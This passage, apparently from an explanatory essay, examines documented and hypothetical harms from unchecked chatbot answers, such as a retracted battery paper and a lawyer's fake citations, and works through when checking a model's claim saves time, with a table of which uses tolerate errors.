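The clearest documented harms come from outside materials science. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* describes a lawyer who got into trouble in 2023 after using ChatGPT to research a legal brief that cited nonexistent cases. In the summer of 2026, the Dutch Council of State, the highest court for education disputes, ruled on three students accused of AI fraud. It cleared one whose thesis contained AI hallucinations and ruled against the other two, according to Vox magazine's *AI in scriptie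 is niet altijd fraude, oordeelt hoogste onderwijsrechter* (2026).

In one well-known case of unchecked chatbot text in materials science, the journal *Surfaces and Interfaces* published a 2024 paper on lithium battery separators whose introduction began "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic". The journal later retracted the paper. The authors, reviewers and editors had all let that sentence through, although it makes no false claim about a material. A factual error, such as a reversed claim about a lattice, would have been much harder to spot.

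Automation has also led to disputed claims about new materials. In 2023 researchers reported that an automated laboratory in California had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Chemists who re-examined the data in 2024 concluded that none of the compounds was new. They found that about two thirds were probably known compounds in which different metals share sites at random, whereas the predicted structures gave each metal its own site. This discrepancy resembles a site error, but it came from calculations and automated analysis of X-ray patterns, not from a chatbot's explanation.

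Neither case shows that a chatbot's false statement about a material led to a wasted experiment. Such a statement could plausibly waste the battery chemist's discs or the robot's samples, and an engineer might choose the wrong transistor after reading, incorrectly, that germanium shrinks silicon's lattice, but none of these harms is documented. Claude did make errors when extracting lattice parameters, but the researchers found them while checking its work.

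Such harm could be common even if few cases are documented, because laboratories seldom publish failed experiments, and a chemist who blames a poor result on cracks won't trace it to a chatbot's wrong answer.

### When relying on a model makes sense

The dermatology experiment also supports relying on the model. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. If the physicians had copied every answer, they would have scored about five percentage points higher than they did using their own judgement. They resisted 31 wrong answers but failed to adopt 61 right ones.

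Blindly copying answers would not work as well everywhere. The questions came from published benchmarks, which the underlying model may have seen in training. On open-ended questions about recent cases, CORA with a Llama 4 model was right 62.2% of the time. That was a different kind of test, so the gap in accuracy doesn't measure only the effect of unfamiliar cases.

People and reference works also make mistakes. The physicians got 29% of the questions wrong on their own, and two distances in BaLiH₃ were swapped in a materials database. Many people see the same printed or shared error, so someone can find it and publish a correction. A chatbot may give a false answer to one person in a private conversation, where nobody else can correct it.

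Checking an answer can also take less time than finding it from scratch. If a check takes time t, a full search takes S and the answer is wrong with probability q, then asking a model and checking its answer takes

t + qS

on average, assuming that the check always catches an error. Illingworth estimates that asking for the original source takes about two minutes. If a full search takes 30 minutes and one answer in five is wrong, the average is 2 + 0.2 × 30 = 8 minutes. The advantage disappears if the user needs 20 claims and has to check each one separately, because the checks alone take 40 minutes.

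Checking a claim saves time on average when t is less than qL, where t is the time the check takes, q is the chance that the claim is wrong, and L is the time the error would waste. For a claim with a 2% chance of being wrong, a two-minute check saves time on average if the error would waste more than 100 minutes. The chemist's two weeks of making zirconia discs is about 80 working hours, so skipping that check would lose 96 minutes on average.

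People seem, to some extent, to weigh the effort of checking an answer against the risk of trusting it. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which explanations prevented blind acceptance only if they made checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. But people are especially likely to skip checks when they have a lot to think about, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes. A confident tone also makes it harder to decide whether to check, because it hides how likely the answer is to be wrong.

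Whether a use tolerates errors depends mostly on whether a later step will test the claim before it does damage.

| Use of the answer | What happens if it is wrong | Tolerates errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding search terms or papers | The reader finds nothing useful | Yes |
| Adding a material to a list for testing | The test rejects it | Yes, if tests are cheap |
| Drafting text for a specialist to check | The specialist may correct it | Partly |
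| Removing a material from the list | Nobody tests the material | No |
| Filling a database without review | Other people use the false value | No |
| Setting a load or temperature limit for a part | The part may fail in use | No |

The same false claim can lead a laboratory to add a material to its test list or to remove one. A laboratory that adds 12% zirconia because of a wrong answer, but still tests 8%, only has to test one extra sample. If it drops 8% from the list, its own measurements can't reveal the mistake.

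*What do Large Language Models know about materials?* (2025) examines whether general-purpose models could replace the data sources that engineers normally use. In design work, an engineer choosing which five alloys to read about can accept a rough strength value from a model, because the data sheets will give the correct one. But the engineer needs a data sheet or a measurement to decide how thick to make a bracket.
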